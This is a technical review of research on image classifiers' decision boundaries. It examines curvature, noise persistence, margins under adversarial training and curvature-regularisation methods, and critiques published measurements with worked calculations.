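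The other formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, does use the unit normal, and the test results do not show a real error. For a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, Paiton and colleagues report an average error of 1/(nr). The formula gives n − 1 correct curvatures and a zero along the normal. Counting that zero as a principal curvature that should equal 1/r gives exactly the reported error.

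Computing all the curvatures takes a lot of computation, because the Hessian has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Moosavi Dezfooli therefore estimates the mean curvature by averaging vᵀSv over random directions v, which requires only products of the Hessian with single vectors. But the mean can be small even when the boundary bends strongly in some directions. If a CIFAR-10 boundary has a curvature of 1 in ten directions and is flat in the other 3,061, the mean is 0.003, and a slice along a random direction will almost always look flat. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 would still move this boundary by about 0.3, because the shift depends on the sum of the curvatures, which is 10. The mean can also be small because curvatures of opposite sign cancel.

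### Networks with no curvature to measure

Many networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into a huge number of cells and every score is a linear function within each cell. All second derivatives are therefore zero inside a cell. The boundary consists of flat facets and bends only at the creases where they meet, where the Hessian does not exist. The shape operator is zero at almost every point, even if the boundary as a whole is strongly curved. Similarly, a polygon with 1,000 sides has zero curvature at almost every point, although it is almost a circle.

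One can instead compare the gradients at two points a small distance apart, but a curvature measured this way is meaningful only together with that distance. If the polygon has a radius of 1, each side is about 0.006 long. A step much shorter than a side usually gives a curvature of 0, and a much longer one gives about 1.

Paiton and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the ELU, which has an exponential curve in place of the flat half, and trained the networks from scratch. They report that this had little effect on accuracy with or without attacks. The curvatures of the new networks are well defined, but the boundaries of the original ReLU networks may bend by a different amount, even though accuracy is similar.

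*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) defines flatness without derivatives, by requiring the boundary near an image to stay between two parallel planes. For a margin of 1 and a tolerance of 10%, everything on the near side of a plane at distance 0.9 must have the image's class, and everything beyond a plane at 1.1 must have another class. This condition applies only within a chosen distance of the image, and it allows small creases between the planes.

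Some studies measure the curvature of the training loss instead of the curvature of the boundary. The two can differ greatly. The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) has a flat boundary, and its usual loss for a correct label is log(1 + exp(−score)). Along w, the second derivative of this loss is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the correct class. On the boundary p = 0.5, so the second derivative is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, and the loss is strongly curved even though the boundary is flat. At a score of 10, p(1 − p) is only about 0.00005, so the loss around a confidently classified image can be almost flat even if the boundary farther away bends sharply. Boundary thickness also depends on the scores, so it can change while the boundary stays in place.

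### Noise as a probe

Measuring a boundary with random noise requires no derivatives. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) call a point (γ, σ)-stable if at least a fraction γ of its noisy copies at noise level σ keep its class. The point's γ-persistence is the largest noise level up to which it remains stable. Franceschi and colleagues had earlier used nearly the same quantity, the smallest scale of noise that changes the classifier's answer with a given probability.

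For a flat boundary at distance t, the share of copies that keep the class is Φ(t/σ). Setting this equal to γ gives

persistence = t / Φ⁻¹(γ)

This is about 1.9t for γ = 0.7, 0.78t for γ = 0.9 and 0.43t for γ = 0.99. Persistence is a noise level per entry and t is the length of a whole vector, so they can be compared only through this formula. Persistence contains the same information as a smoothing certificate. If a point has a 0.7-persistence of σ, the smoothed classifier at that noise level has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.7), or 0.52σ, there.

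A program can find the persistence by bisection on the noise level. Bell and colleagues' version starts with levels of 0.5 and 1.5 and widens this range until the point is stable at the lower level and unstable at the upper one. As with bisection along a line, the search may miss an earlier crossing if the share falls below γ and then rises back above it.

Random noise can miss a boundary that is very close, because in d dimensions a random step must typically be about √d times the shortest distance to a flat boundary to reach it. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the same factor applies to boundaries that curve only slightly. The paper also considers the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions, which lowers the factor to about √(d/m) for a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 images, the factor is about 55 for a single random direction, but only about 10 if an attacker can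 choose any combination of 30 random directions.

### Predicting the nearest error from noise

Ford and colleagues used the flat-boundary formula in the other direction, to predict the margin from the error rate. If a share μ of the noisy copies at level σ are wrong, a flat boundary must lie at a distance of

t = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. At this noise level, a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 5.54, so the noisy copies are typically more than 20 times as far from the image as the nearest error.

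Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on five networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some trained on clean images and others with noise or adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level that produces a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most images, the result was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that a flat boundary with the same error rate in noise would be about as close to the images, so the nearby errors can be explained without a strangely shaped boundary. However, the attack searched only up to a distance of 1, and for many images it may have missed closer errors.

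For a single image, the predicted distance can be far too large or far too small. If the wrong class occupies a thin needle whose tip comes within 0.1 of the image, almost no noisy copies land in it, and the prediction is far too large. The prediction is far too small if the image is at the centre of a ball of radius 14.3 in CIFAR-10 space, with another class everywhere outside. At σ = 0.25, about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall outside the ball, so the formula predicts a distance of 0.63 instead of 14.3.

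A weaker statement holds for every classifier. If the classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that among all error regions with the same probability, a half-space is farthest from the typical noisy copy. The bound does not apply to the clean image at the centre. In the ball example, the clean image is 14.3 from the nearest error, although at least half the noisy copies are within 0.63 of one.

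Noise is also useful for checking attacks, because counting errors requires no gradients. Ford and colleagues examined several defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that earlier work had shown to hide gradients without moving the errors farther from the inputs. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. But a robust network can also fail this check. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small changes to each pixel, yet it labels only 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round pixel values to black or white. Rounding removes small changes, but large random changes can still push pixels over the threshold.

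### The persistence of adversarial examples

Bell and colleagues used persistence to test whether adversarial examples lie in unusual parts of their class regions. They started with one MNIST image of a 1 and made nine adversarial examples from it, one for each other digit. They then drew 1,000 noisy copies of each image at each of 100 noise levels up to 1.6. The original kept its class under much more noise than the adversarial examples did. In a larger test on the same type of network, 1,800 adversarial examples also tended to have much lower 0.7-persistence than 1,800 ordinary images.

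They then compared networks of different sizes, using 300 natural and 300 adversarial images for each. They give the size of an attack as a root-mean-square change per pixel, a definition that Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, states explicitly. Multiplying by √784, or 28, gives the Euclidean lengths in this selection of their results:

| Network | Test accuracy | Average attack length | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
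|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, weak weight penalty | 92.1% | 3.4 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, medium penalty | 90.8% | 5.0 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| One layer, strong penalty | 86.9% | 7.8 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 97.3% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.6% | 2.4 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 95.9% | 2.5 | 3.33 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
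| Convolutional, 32 channels | 99.0% | 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 2.8 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

In the convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, adversarial examples have much lower persistence than natural images. The difference is small in the networks with two hidden layers, and in the one-layer networks adversarial examples have higher persistence. Bell and colleagues attribute this reversal to the large changes needed to fool the one-layer networks, which often produce images that are more stable than natural ones.

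They attacked ImageNet photographs of goldfinches with six methods and 28 target classes. Average persistence fell from 0.0155 for natural images to 0.0049 for adversarial ones in AlexNet, and from 0.0146 to 0.0011 in VGG16, both older networks. The units are unclear. If the values were noise levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of about four brightness levels would destabilise an ordinary photograph, yet the paper's plots for a single goldfinch cover noise levels up to 2. The ratios of natural to adversarial persistence, about 3 for AlexNet and 13 for VGG16, are therefore safer to use than the values.

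### How much follows from being close to the boundary?

An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just after crossing the boundary, so the resulting image will have low persistence even if the boundary is flat. In the 512-channel network, the adversarial persistence of 0.093 corresponds to a point 0.05 past a flat boundary, which is less than 2% of the average attack length. Bell and colleagues do not report how far past the boundary their adversarial examples lie. The low values in the table are therefore not evidence that these examples occupy narrow or sharply curved regions.

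The one-layer networks support this simpler explanation, since their boundaries should be flat or nearly so. In the network with the strong penalty, the two persistences correspond to a natural image 1.0 before the boundary and an adversarial one 6.4 past it. These distances add up to 7.4, close to the average attack length of 7.8. The attack seems to have moved these images far into the other class. In the other two one-layer networks, the sums are well below the attack lengths, perhaps because noisy copies can also cross into the remaining eight classes.

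The results for natural images in the larger networks do not fit a single flat boundary. If the 512-channel network had a flat boundary at the average attack length of 2.8, the images' persistence would be about 5.3, but it is only 0.79. This may be because the attack missed closer errors. The noise also tests points much farther from the image, since a noise vector at this level has a length of about 22, and the class region may end before that distance.

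Bell and colleagues found stronger evidence of curvature by measuring persistence along a line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 classified as an indigo bunting. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall linearly to zero at the crossing and then rise at the same rate on the other side. Instead, it dropped sharply at the boundary, and they inferred that the boundary curves in favour of the natural image's class. This comparison is fairer because it includes points equally close to the boundary on both sides, but they show it for only a few image pairs.

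A gently curved boundary can also cause such a drop, even if the adversarial region is not narrow. Suppose the wrong class's region bulges towards the photograph like a sphere of radius 1,000, in all of the roughly 150,000 directions along the surface. For small noise, a point at distance t from the boundary keeps its class with a probability of about Φ(t/σ + 75σ) on the natural side and Φ(t/σ − 75σ) on the adversarial side. At t = 0.01, the natural point's probability stays above about 96%, at least until the noise reaches other parts of the boundary. The adversarial point has a 0.7-persistence of 0.0086, less than half the 0.019 for a flat boundary, although the surface would look flat in any two-dimensional slice at this scale.

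Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis reports the same direction of curvature using second derivatives. The mean curvature was usually negative when measured from a natural image and positive when measured from an image that an attack had just moved across the boundary. The two images can be on opposite sides of the same piece of the boundary, which bends away from one and around the other. The sign of the curvature was enough to tell the two kinds of images apart in 93% to 97% of CIFAR-10 cases. On ImageNet, this method was less accurate when the attack's change was two or five times as large, which would be expected if the method depends on the boundary's shape very close to the image.

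Bell and colleagues also found that as they added more noise to an adversarial example, the network's most common prediction was often a third class, neither the adversarial class nor the original one. This does not fit a flat boundary between two classes. The noise must have reached regions beyond the boundary that the attack crossed. The result may reflect how the network classifies very noisy images in general more than the shape of the boundary near the adversarial example.

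### The angle at which a path meets the boundary

To explain the sudden drop, Bell and colleagues measured the angle at which straight lines cross the boundary. They used bisection to find the crossing and drew 5,000 random points close to it, with σ = 0.000001. An attack then pushed each point across the boundary, and bisection located where it crossed. These new crossings form a small, nearly flat patch of the boundary. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, can find the direction in which they vary least, which is the estimated normal.

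Lines between two test images and lines from a test image to an adversarial example both tended to cross the decision boundary at an oblique angle, but the adversarial lines were closer to perpendicular. Bell and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples lie near regions surrounded by negatively curved structures, whose surfaces meet the lines between data points at relatively small angles.

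The difference in angles would appear even if the boundary were flat. The shortest route to any smooth surface meets it at 90°, so an attack that looks for a short route should cross at a fairly steep angle, even if it is imperfect. A line between two test images is not chosen to be a short route to the boundary, and in many dimensions such a line is usually almost parallel to the surface it crosses. For a random line and a flat surface in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, the typical angle is only about 2°. Oblique crossings alone are therefore weak evidence for the conjecture.

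The estimated normal also needs checking, because Bell and colleagues say the calculation becomes unstable when the variation in that direction is very small. They put its precision at 0.003, which they consider sufficient for these angles. For a network with known weights, the gradient of f_i − f_j gives the normal directly, so the estimate could be checked against it without further sampling.

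## What does adversarial training do to the distance and curvature of the boundary?

Measurements published between 2018 and 2026 consistently show that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the images and leaves it flatter near them. It is less clear how much of the flattening is a real change of shape, and published results seem to conflict on which way an ordinary network's boundary bends.

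### Where the boundary of a standard network bends

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. Almost all of the roughly 3,000 curvatures at a point were close to zero. A few were large, and these skewed negative.

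The boundary curved most along similar directions for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and condensed them into a set of 200. Near new images, the boundary curved far more along the leading directions of this set than along random ones. Adversarial changes also concentrated in these 200 directions. A random change has about 25% of its length (√(200/3,072)) within 200 of the 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial changes had 64% of their length within the set on LeNet and 60% on NiN, while the difference between two images had only 10% and 9%, respectively.

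Moosavi Dezfooli tested a single shared direction of this kind on ImageNet. Adding a change with a Euclidean length of about 8, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, altered the network's answer for 67.2% of unseen photographs. Random changes do so for about 10%. The boundary of a standard network is therefore nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few that matter a great deal to an attacker, so measuring only along random directions could miss most of what adversarial training does.

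### Adversarial fine-tuning flattens the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, then trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the training set) on adversarial examples. They did the same with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, using 10 epochs of adversarial training. Comparing the same network before and after avoids the other differences that arise between two networks trained from scratch. The adversarial examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation.

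They then drew slices of the input space, each containing an image, the normal direction and one random direction. After fine-tuning, the boundary in these slices was farther from the image and straighter. However, they showed only a few slices, and their numerical measurements were of the loss instead of the boundary. They estimated the Hessian of the loss at 100 test images by comparing gradients at two nearby points. The Hessian's eigenvalues fell sharply on both datasets.

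Attack results also suggest that the loss became closer to linear after fine-tuning. If the loss is linear within the attack's budget, the first gradient already gives the worst allowed change, and further steps gain nothing. With a budget of 4 brightness levels per pixel on CIFAR-10, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack but only 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the gap fell from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1.

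The loss can become flatter without the boundary becoming flatter. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, halving all three numbers leaves the boundary unchanged but lowers the curvature of the loss there from 6.25 to 1.56. Adversarial training could lower the measured eigenvalues in the same way, by making the scores less steep.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also made a measurement that is more informative about the boundary, comparing the gradient of the loss with the direction in which the loss curves most. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine of the angle between them was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. At the boundary, the gradient points roughly along the normal, and curvature along the normal does not bend the surface. The measurement was made at the images, but if the same alignment holds at the boundary, the largest curvature left after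 fine-tuning mostly describes how the loss rises on the way to the boundary. Before fine-tuning, much more of it was along the boundary, where it can bend the surface. This fits the straighter slices.

### How the margin changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that standard training brings the boundary closer to the images after the first epoch. They used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each epoch. In a freshly initialised network, the images lie very close to the boundary. The average margin jumps during the first epoch and then declines, quickly at first and more slowly later. It keeps declining even when the error rates are already low, and it is about the same for training and test images.

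They then replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples from projected gradient descent. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average margin stayed much larger than the standard network's and shrank later and less. On MNIST, it grew slightly during training and ended nearly twice as large as the standard network's in Euclidean distance. The training attack limited perturbations in the maximum norm, so the gain carried over to the Euclidean norm.

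Margins probably don't shrink under standard training because the networks are too small to be accurate and keep a wide margin at the same time. With adversarial training, the same MNIST architecture kept a wide margin and had a test error close to the best it could reach. Overfitting is also a poor explanation, because margins shrank while the test error was still falling.

Mickisch and colleagues suggest instead that the loss penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them, leaving them correctly classified but still very close to it. Consistent with this, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they got closer during both standard and adversarial training. Adversarial training kept up the average distance to the boundary by holding the distances of correctly classified images steady. The suggestion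 does not fully explain the results, because correctly classified images also generally got closer to the boundary under standard training, and newly corrected images do not account for all of that decrease.

DeepFool gives only an upper bound on each margin. When it failed on an image, Mickisch and colleagues added Gaussian noise and tried again from the noisy copy, which can produce a boundary crossing much farther away than the nearest one. If DeepFool failed more often on the adversarially trained networks, these retries would exaggerate their advantage.

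### Many directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues measured distances to the boundary in more than one direction by applying their search for the 50 closest perpendicular directions to two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet-50 pair and a larger WideResNet-70 pair. One network in each pair had standard training and the other had adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The pretrained networks were released in 2019 and 2020, so these 2026 measurements describe fairly old models.

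They used 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For a change of length 0.5 in the closest direction, the accuracy was 0% for the standard network and 65.4% for the adversarially trained one. These percentages are the share of the 100 images that survive the change, multiplied by each network's accuracy on unaltered images (95.25% and 90.83%). Dividing by that accuracy gives back the number of images whose boundary lies beyond each length:

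| Length of the change | Standard, closest direction | Adversarial, closest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

The median distance in the closest direction is between 0.1 and 0.25 for the standard network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. Many of the adversarially trained network's margins thus exceed its training budget, but 28 of the 100 fall short. The search can miss closer boundary crossings, so the true counts may be lower in every column.

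The same difference appears on MNIST. After adversarial training, 70% of images kept their predicted class when changed by a length of 2 in the direction in which the boundary was closest, against 2% after standard training. Of the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the WideResNet had the more distant boundary. The two standard networks had boundaries at nearly the same distance, although one network was much larger, so the training method affected distance far more than the architecture did.

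The tenth direction is almost as useful to an attacker as the first. The standard network's boundary is still within 0.25 of 89 images in that direction. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or the tips of sharp protrusions.

The search found 50 perpendicular directions for every image on both networks. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat surfaces separating an image's class from the others. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, an exact search on such a classifier would find at most nine of these directions, because any further one would leave all nine score differences unchanged. The boundary of the adversarially trained network must therefore still bend or have many pieces.

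An imperfect search could find extra crossings of a flat surface, but they would be far away. If the first direction were 10° off the normal, the nearest crossing perpendicular to it would be almost six times as far away as the first. Between the first and tenth directions, the median distance grows by less than a factor of four in the adversarially trained network and by less than a factor of 2.5 in the standard one.

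Paiton and colleagues divided the largest distance they found along random combinations of these directions by the largest distance along the original directions. With two directions, the ratio is 1 if the boundary is a circle centred on the image. If the boundary consists of two perpendicular lines equally far from the image, the ratio is √2 along the diagonal between them, and it can be larger if the lines bulge towards the image. Adversarial training consistently lowered the ratio, so the distance to the boundary varies less from one direction to another.

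Excluding boundary crossings outside the valid pixel range affected the standard network more than the adversarially trained one, for which at least 60% of the sampled directions remained. It therefore probably removed more of the standard network's large distances, so the real difference in the ratio may be greater.

### Flatter, most clearly where attacks go

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in the ELU versions of the networks, using 50 of the images and ten directions for each image. They also measured boundary points on lines between pairs of test images. These points are usually farther from both images.

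The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between test images. Adversarial training flattened both regions, but flattened the one near adversarial examples more. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, with and without adversarial training, so flattening reduced the magnitude of individual curvatures without removing either sign. A smaller check on the WideResNet pair, with 10 images and 8 directions each, gave similar results.

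To measure curvature within a chosen set of directions, they restricted the shape operator S to those directions. If the rows of a matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the set, the restricted operator is PSPᵀ, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures within the set. Within random directions, the standard and adversarially trained networks differed only moderately. Within the directions that an attack had found, the curvatures were much larger and the difference between the networks was clearer. This matches the earlier finding of Fawzi and colleagues that a standard network's boundary bends along a few directions that adversarial changes tend to follow, so those are the directions in which its curvature can fall the most.

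### Is the boundary flatter, or only farther away?

Curvature has units of one over length, so a boundary can become flatter just by moving outwards. Suppose an image is at the centre of a ball-shaped region of radius 0.2, whose surface has a curvature of 5. If training enlarges the ball to a radius of 1, the curvature falls to 1. The surface is five times flatter by this measure, but the region is still a ball centred on the image, and curvature multiplied by distance is still 1.

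The product of distance and curvature is a better test of the boundary's shape than curvature alone. Moosavi Dezfooli derives bounds on robustness that depend on this product, and therefore scales plots of the boundary by each image's margin. Paiton and colleagues report distances and curvatures separately. Since the margins grew several times over, the curvatures near an image would have to fall by a larger factor to show that the boundary had changed shape as well as position.

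There is some evidence that adversarial training did more than enlarge the regions. It lowered the ratio between distances within a set of directions, a ratio that would stay the same if a region merely grew. Also, after fine-tuning, one-step and 20-step attacks with the same fixed budget performed almost equally well. This is weaker evidence about the boundary because a one-step attack's success depends on the scores and gradients throughout the budget. Multiplying each measured curvature by the distance at the same boundary point would answer the question for these networks without new measurements.

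### Which classes lie nearby

Crossing the boundary in different directions can lead to different classes. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety over the 50 crossings around each image with the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of crossings that lead to a given class. The entropy is zero if all crossings lead to one class and largest if they are spread evenly over all nine possible classes.

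After adversarial training, the ResNet-50's average entropy rose from 1.52 to 1.70. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes, including cars (1.01 to 1.26) and deer (1.41 to 1.98), and fell for birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings a greater variety of classes near each image, which makes closeness in the input space a weaker sign of similar meaning.

The results for the larger network support this only weakly. Its entropy rose for six of the ten classes, one of them by only 0.01, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. For cats, entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in the ResNet but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet. Each class had only ten images, and six rises out of ten is close to what chance would give.

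Distance may also explain part of the increase. The crossings around an image are several times farther away in the adversarially trained network, and a wider search can reach more classes even if their arrangement has not changed. Comparing the two networks at equal distances would not help much, because at a distance of 0.5 the search has crossed the standard network's boundary for every image but the adversarially trained network's for only 28.

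Adversarial training seems to make boundary crossings more meaningful in one respect. In examples from Paiton and colleagues, the changes that make the trained network classify a ship as a car add shapes that look like wheels. One such picture, altered by a change of length 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by a change of length 1.2 is still plainly a horse. A larger margin is therefore not always an improvement, since some changes of this length make the picture ambiguous.

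### Does the boundary bulge towards the image or wrap around it?

The sign of the curvature determines which way smoothing would move the boundary, so it matters whether the published measurements agree. Paiton and colleagues report that standard networks tend to have negative mean curvature near images. They describe negative curvature as the boundary "bowing outward", which sounds like a surface wrapped around the image. By contrast, Bell and colleagues cite the negative curvatures found by Fawzi's group as a sign that class regions are far from convex, and their own persistence measurements suggest that the other class bulges towards the image.

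As before, curvature is positive where the image's own region bulges outward, so that the boundary wraps around the image, and negative where another class's region bulges towards the image.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2018 paper, seems inconsistent about the sign of the boundary's curvature. The text gives a negative mean curvature near natural images, but a table lists it as positive for 97% of them on LeNet and 94% on NiN. The order of the classes may explain this. The curvature is defined as vᵀHv/‖∇F‖, where F is the difference between two class scores and H is its Hessian, so swapping the classes reverses the curvature's sign. In the paper's procedure for detecting altered images, the predicted class's score is subtracted from the rival's, and an image is accepted as unaltered if the average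 curvature is low enough, with zero as the basic threshold. In that order, a negative value means that the rival's region bulges towards the image. The table would describe the same shape if it used the opposite order.

The thesis by Moosavi Dezfooli, which includes this work, supports the same reading. It proves that if the boundary has positive curvature along directions shared by many images, then one small change can fool the network on most of them. This makes sense only if positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 and the boundary curves around the image with a radius of 50. A sideways step of √(2 × 50 − 1), or about 9.9, then crosses it. No sideways step would cross a boundary that is flat or bends away from the image. A negative average curvature must therefore mean that the boundary bulges towards the image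 on average, even though it wraps around the image along some shared directions.

The general formula of Paiton and colleagues has a minus sign and puts the correct class first, so curvature is positive where the boundary wraps around the image. They also remark that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature is greater than the distance to the image. This is true of a surface that wraps around the image, because a more tightly curved one would come closer to the image somewhere else, but a bulge towards the image can be arbitrarily sharp. So their negative curvature also means a bulge towards the image, and "bowing outward" must describe how the surface curves away from the image on either side of the nearest point.

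On this reading, all three groups describe the same shape, so their findings don't conflict. One doubt remains about how Paiton and colleagues calculate curvature. They write the last coordinate of the boundary as a function g of the others, and in two dimensions their formula then gives −g″ wherever the boundary is horizontal. For a circle of radius r with the correct class inside, the formula gives +1/r at the top, where g″ is −1/r, and −1/r at the bottom, where g″ is +1/r, even though the boundary curves around the correct class equally at both points.

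The sign of the curvature therefore depends on which way the last axis points, and the printed method allows any rotation of the axes beforehand. The published code may well fix the direction consistently. The paper's test on spheres can't confirm this, because it treats the correct curvature as known only up to its sign. Running the code at several points on one sphere, with the correct class inside, would show whether the direction is consistent.

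If the signs are consistent, the regions of other classes bulge towards the images in a standard network, on average over all directions, and adversarial training makes these bulges flatter and farther from the images.

### What a flatter boundary gives an attacker

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, point out that the normal direction of a flatter boundary is also easier to estimate. This helps an attacker who can submit images and see the predicted class but has no access to the network's gradients.

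An attacker can estimate the normal to the boundary by starting from a point on it, trying many small random steps and recording which side each one lands on. The attacker adds up the steps that land in the other class and subtracts the rest, so the parts parallel to the boundary mostly cancel. This works best when both outcomes are common, as on a flat boundary, where half the steps land on each side.

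If the other class's region is a ball of radius 5 in CIFAR-10 space and the attacker's steps have a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry (about 2.5 brightness levels), only about one step in 900 lands in the ball. Nearly all the classifier's answers are then the same, so the attacker learns little from each. With a radius of 100, the share of steps that land in the ball rises to 44%. Smaller steps would also help on the sharply curved boundary, but an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files cannot change a pixel by less than one brightness level.

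Adversarial training can therefore reduce the number of queries needed to find the shortest path from an input to the decision boundary. That path is still several times longer than in a standard network, and a better estimate of the boundary's normal does not shorten it.

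## Does reshaping the boundary directly make a network robust?

Adversarial training both moves the boundary away from the images and flattens it, so we cannot tell from measurements of trained networks whether the flattening contributes to robustness. Experiments that deliberately change one property are more informative. Moving the boundary farther from the images increases robustness by definition, so experiments on this distance, the margin, need to test whether training on it directly works better than adversarial training. It is not obvious that reducing the boundary's curvature helps at all.

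### Penalising the curvature of the loss

After measuring the effects of adversarial fine-tuning, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to flatten the loss without training on adversarial examples. Their method is called CURE, for curvature regularisation. Computing the full Hessian H of the loss is too slow for training, but its product with a single direction z needs only two gradients:

Hz ≈ [ ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ] / h

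where h is the length of a small step. The average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. To save time, CURE uses only one direction for each image, the signs of the loss gradient scaled to length 1, because earlier work had found strong curvature along gradient directions. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

They also derived how curvature limits the margin. Suppose the loss is a quadratic function near the image, and the class changes once the loss has risen by c. If the gradient has length G and the largest eigenvalue of H is ν, the shortest change that fools the classifier has a length of at least

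(G/ν) [ √(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1 ]

With G = c = 1, the bound is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. This comparison assumes the networks have the same loss and gradient at the image, but training changes both.

They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with the penalty for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20 gradient steps and a budget of 8 brightness levels:

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
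|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28 | Standard | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE thus achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training. One-step adversarial training uses a point in the same direction from the image as CURE does, but it lowers the loss there instead of keeping the gradient steady. At large budgets, it gives no protection against multi-step attacks. The Hessian's eigenvalues after CURE closely resembled those after adversarial fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that reduced curvature is a cause of robustness and not a by-product. They suggest that the remaining gap between CURE and adversarial training comes from higher-order effects that the penalty misses,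 or from poorly chosen settings.

The size of the neighbourhood that the penalty flattens is unclear. The paper gives h = 1.5 and pixel values from 0 to 255, so a step of size h would change each of the 3,072 entries by only 0.03 brightness levels. If the values ran from 0 to 1 instead, the step would change each entry by about 7 levels, close to the attack's budget.

### Local linearity over the whole budget

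Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max { |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)| : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

When an input x changes by δ, the loss changes by at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ, where γ is the largest error of the linear approximation δ·∇L(x) over all allowed changes. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore adds both terms to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight. A loss below log 2, or about 0.69, means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so if L(x) plus the two terms stays below log 2 for every allowed change, the margin must exceed the budget. In practice this is not a certificate, because a gradient search finds γ only approximately.

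The most telling experiment compares adversarial training with LLR when both use few gradient steps to search. Adversarial training with one or two steps produced a jagged loss, with γ, the measure of non-linearity, around 10, and accuracy under the strongest attack was 0%. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to about 46%. LLR, which penalised γ alone, reached 44.5% with only two steps. Because the two-step methods had the same search budget but penalised different things, the penalty on non-linearity seems to have made the network robust.

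Qin and colleagues also trained the same WideResNet-28 with four methods. One was TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the original and the attacked image. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8 levels, were:

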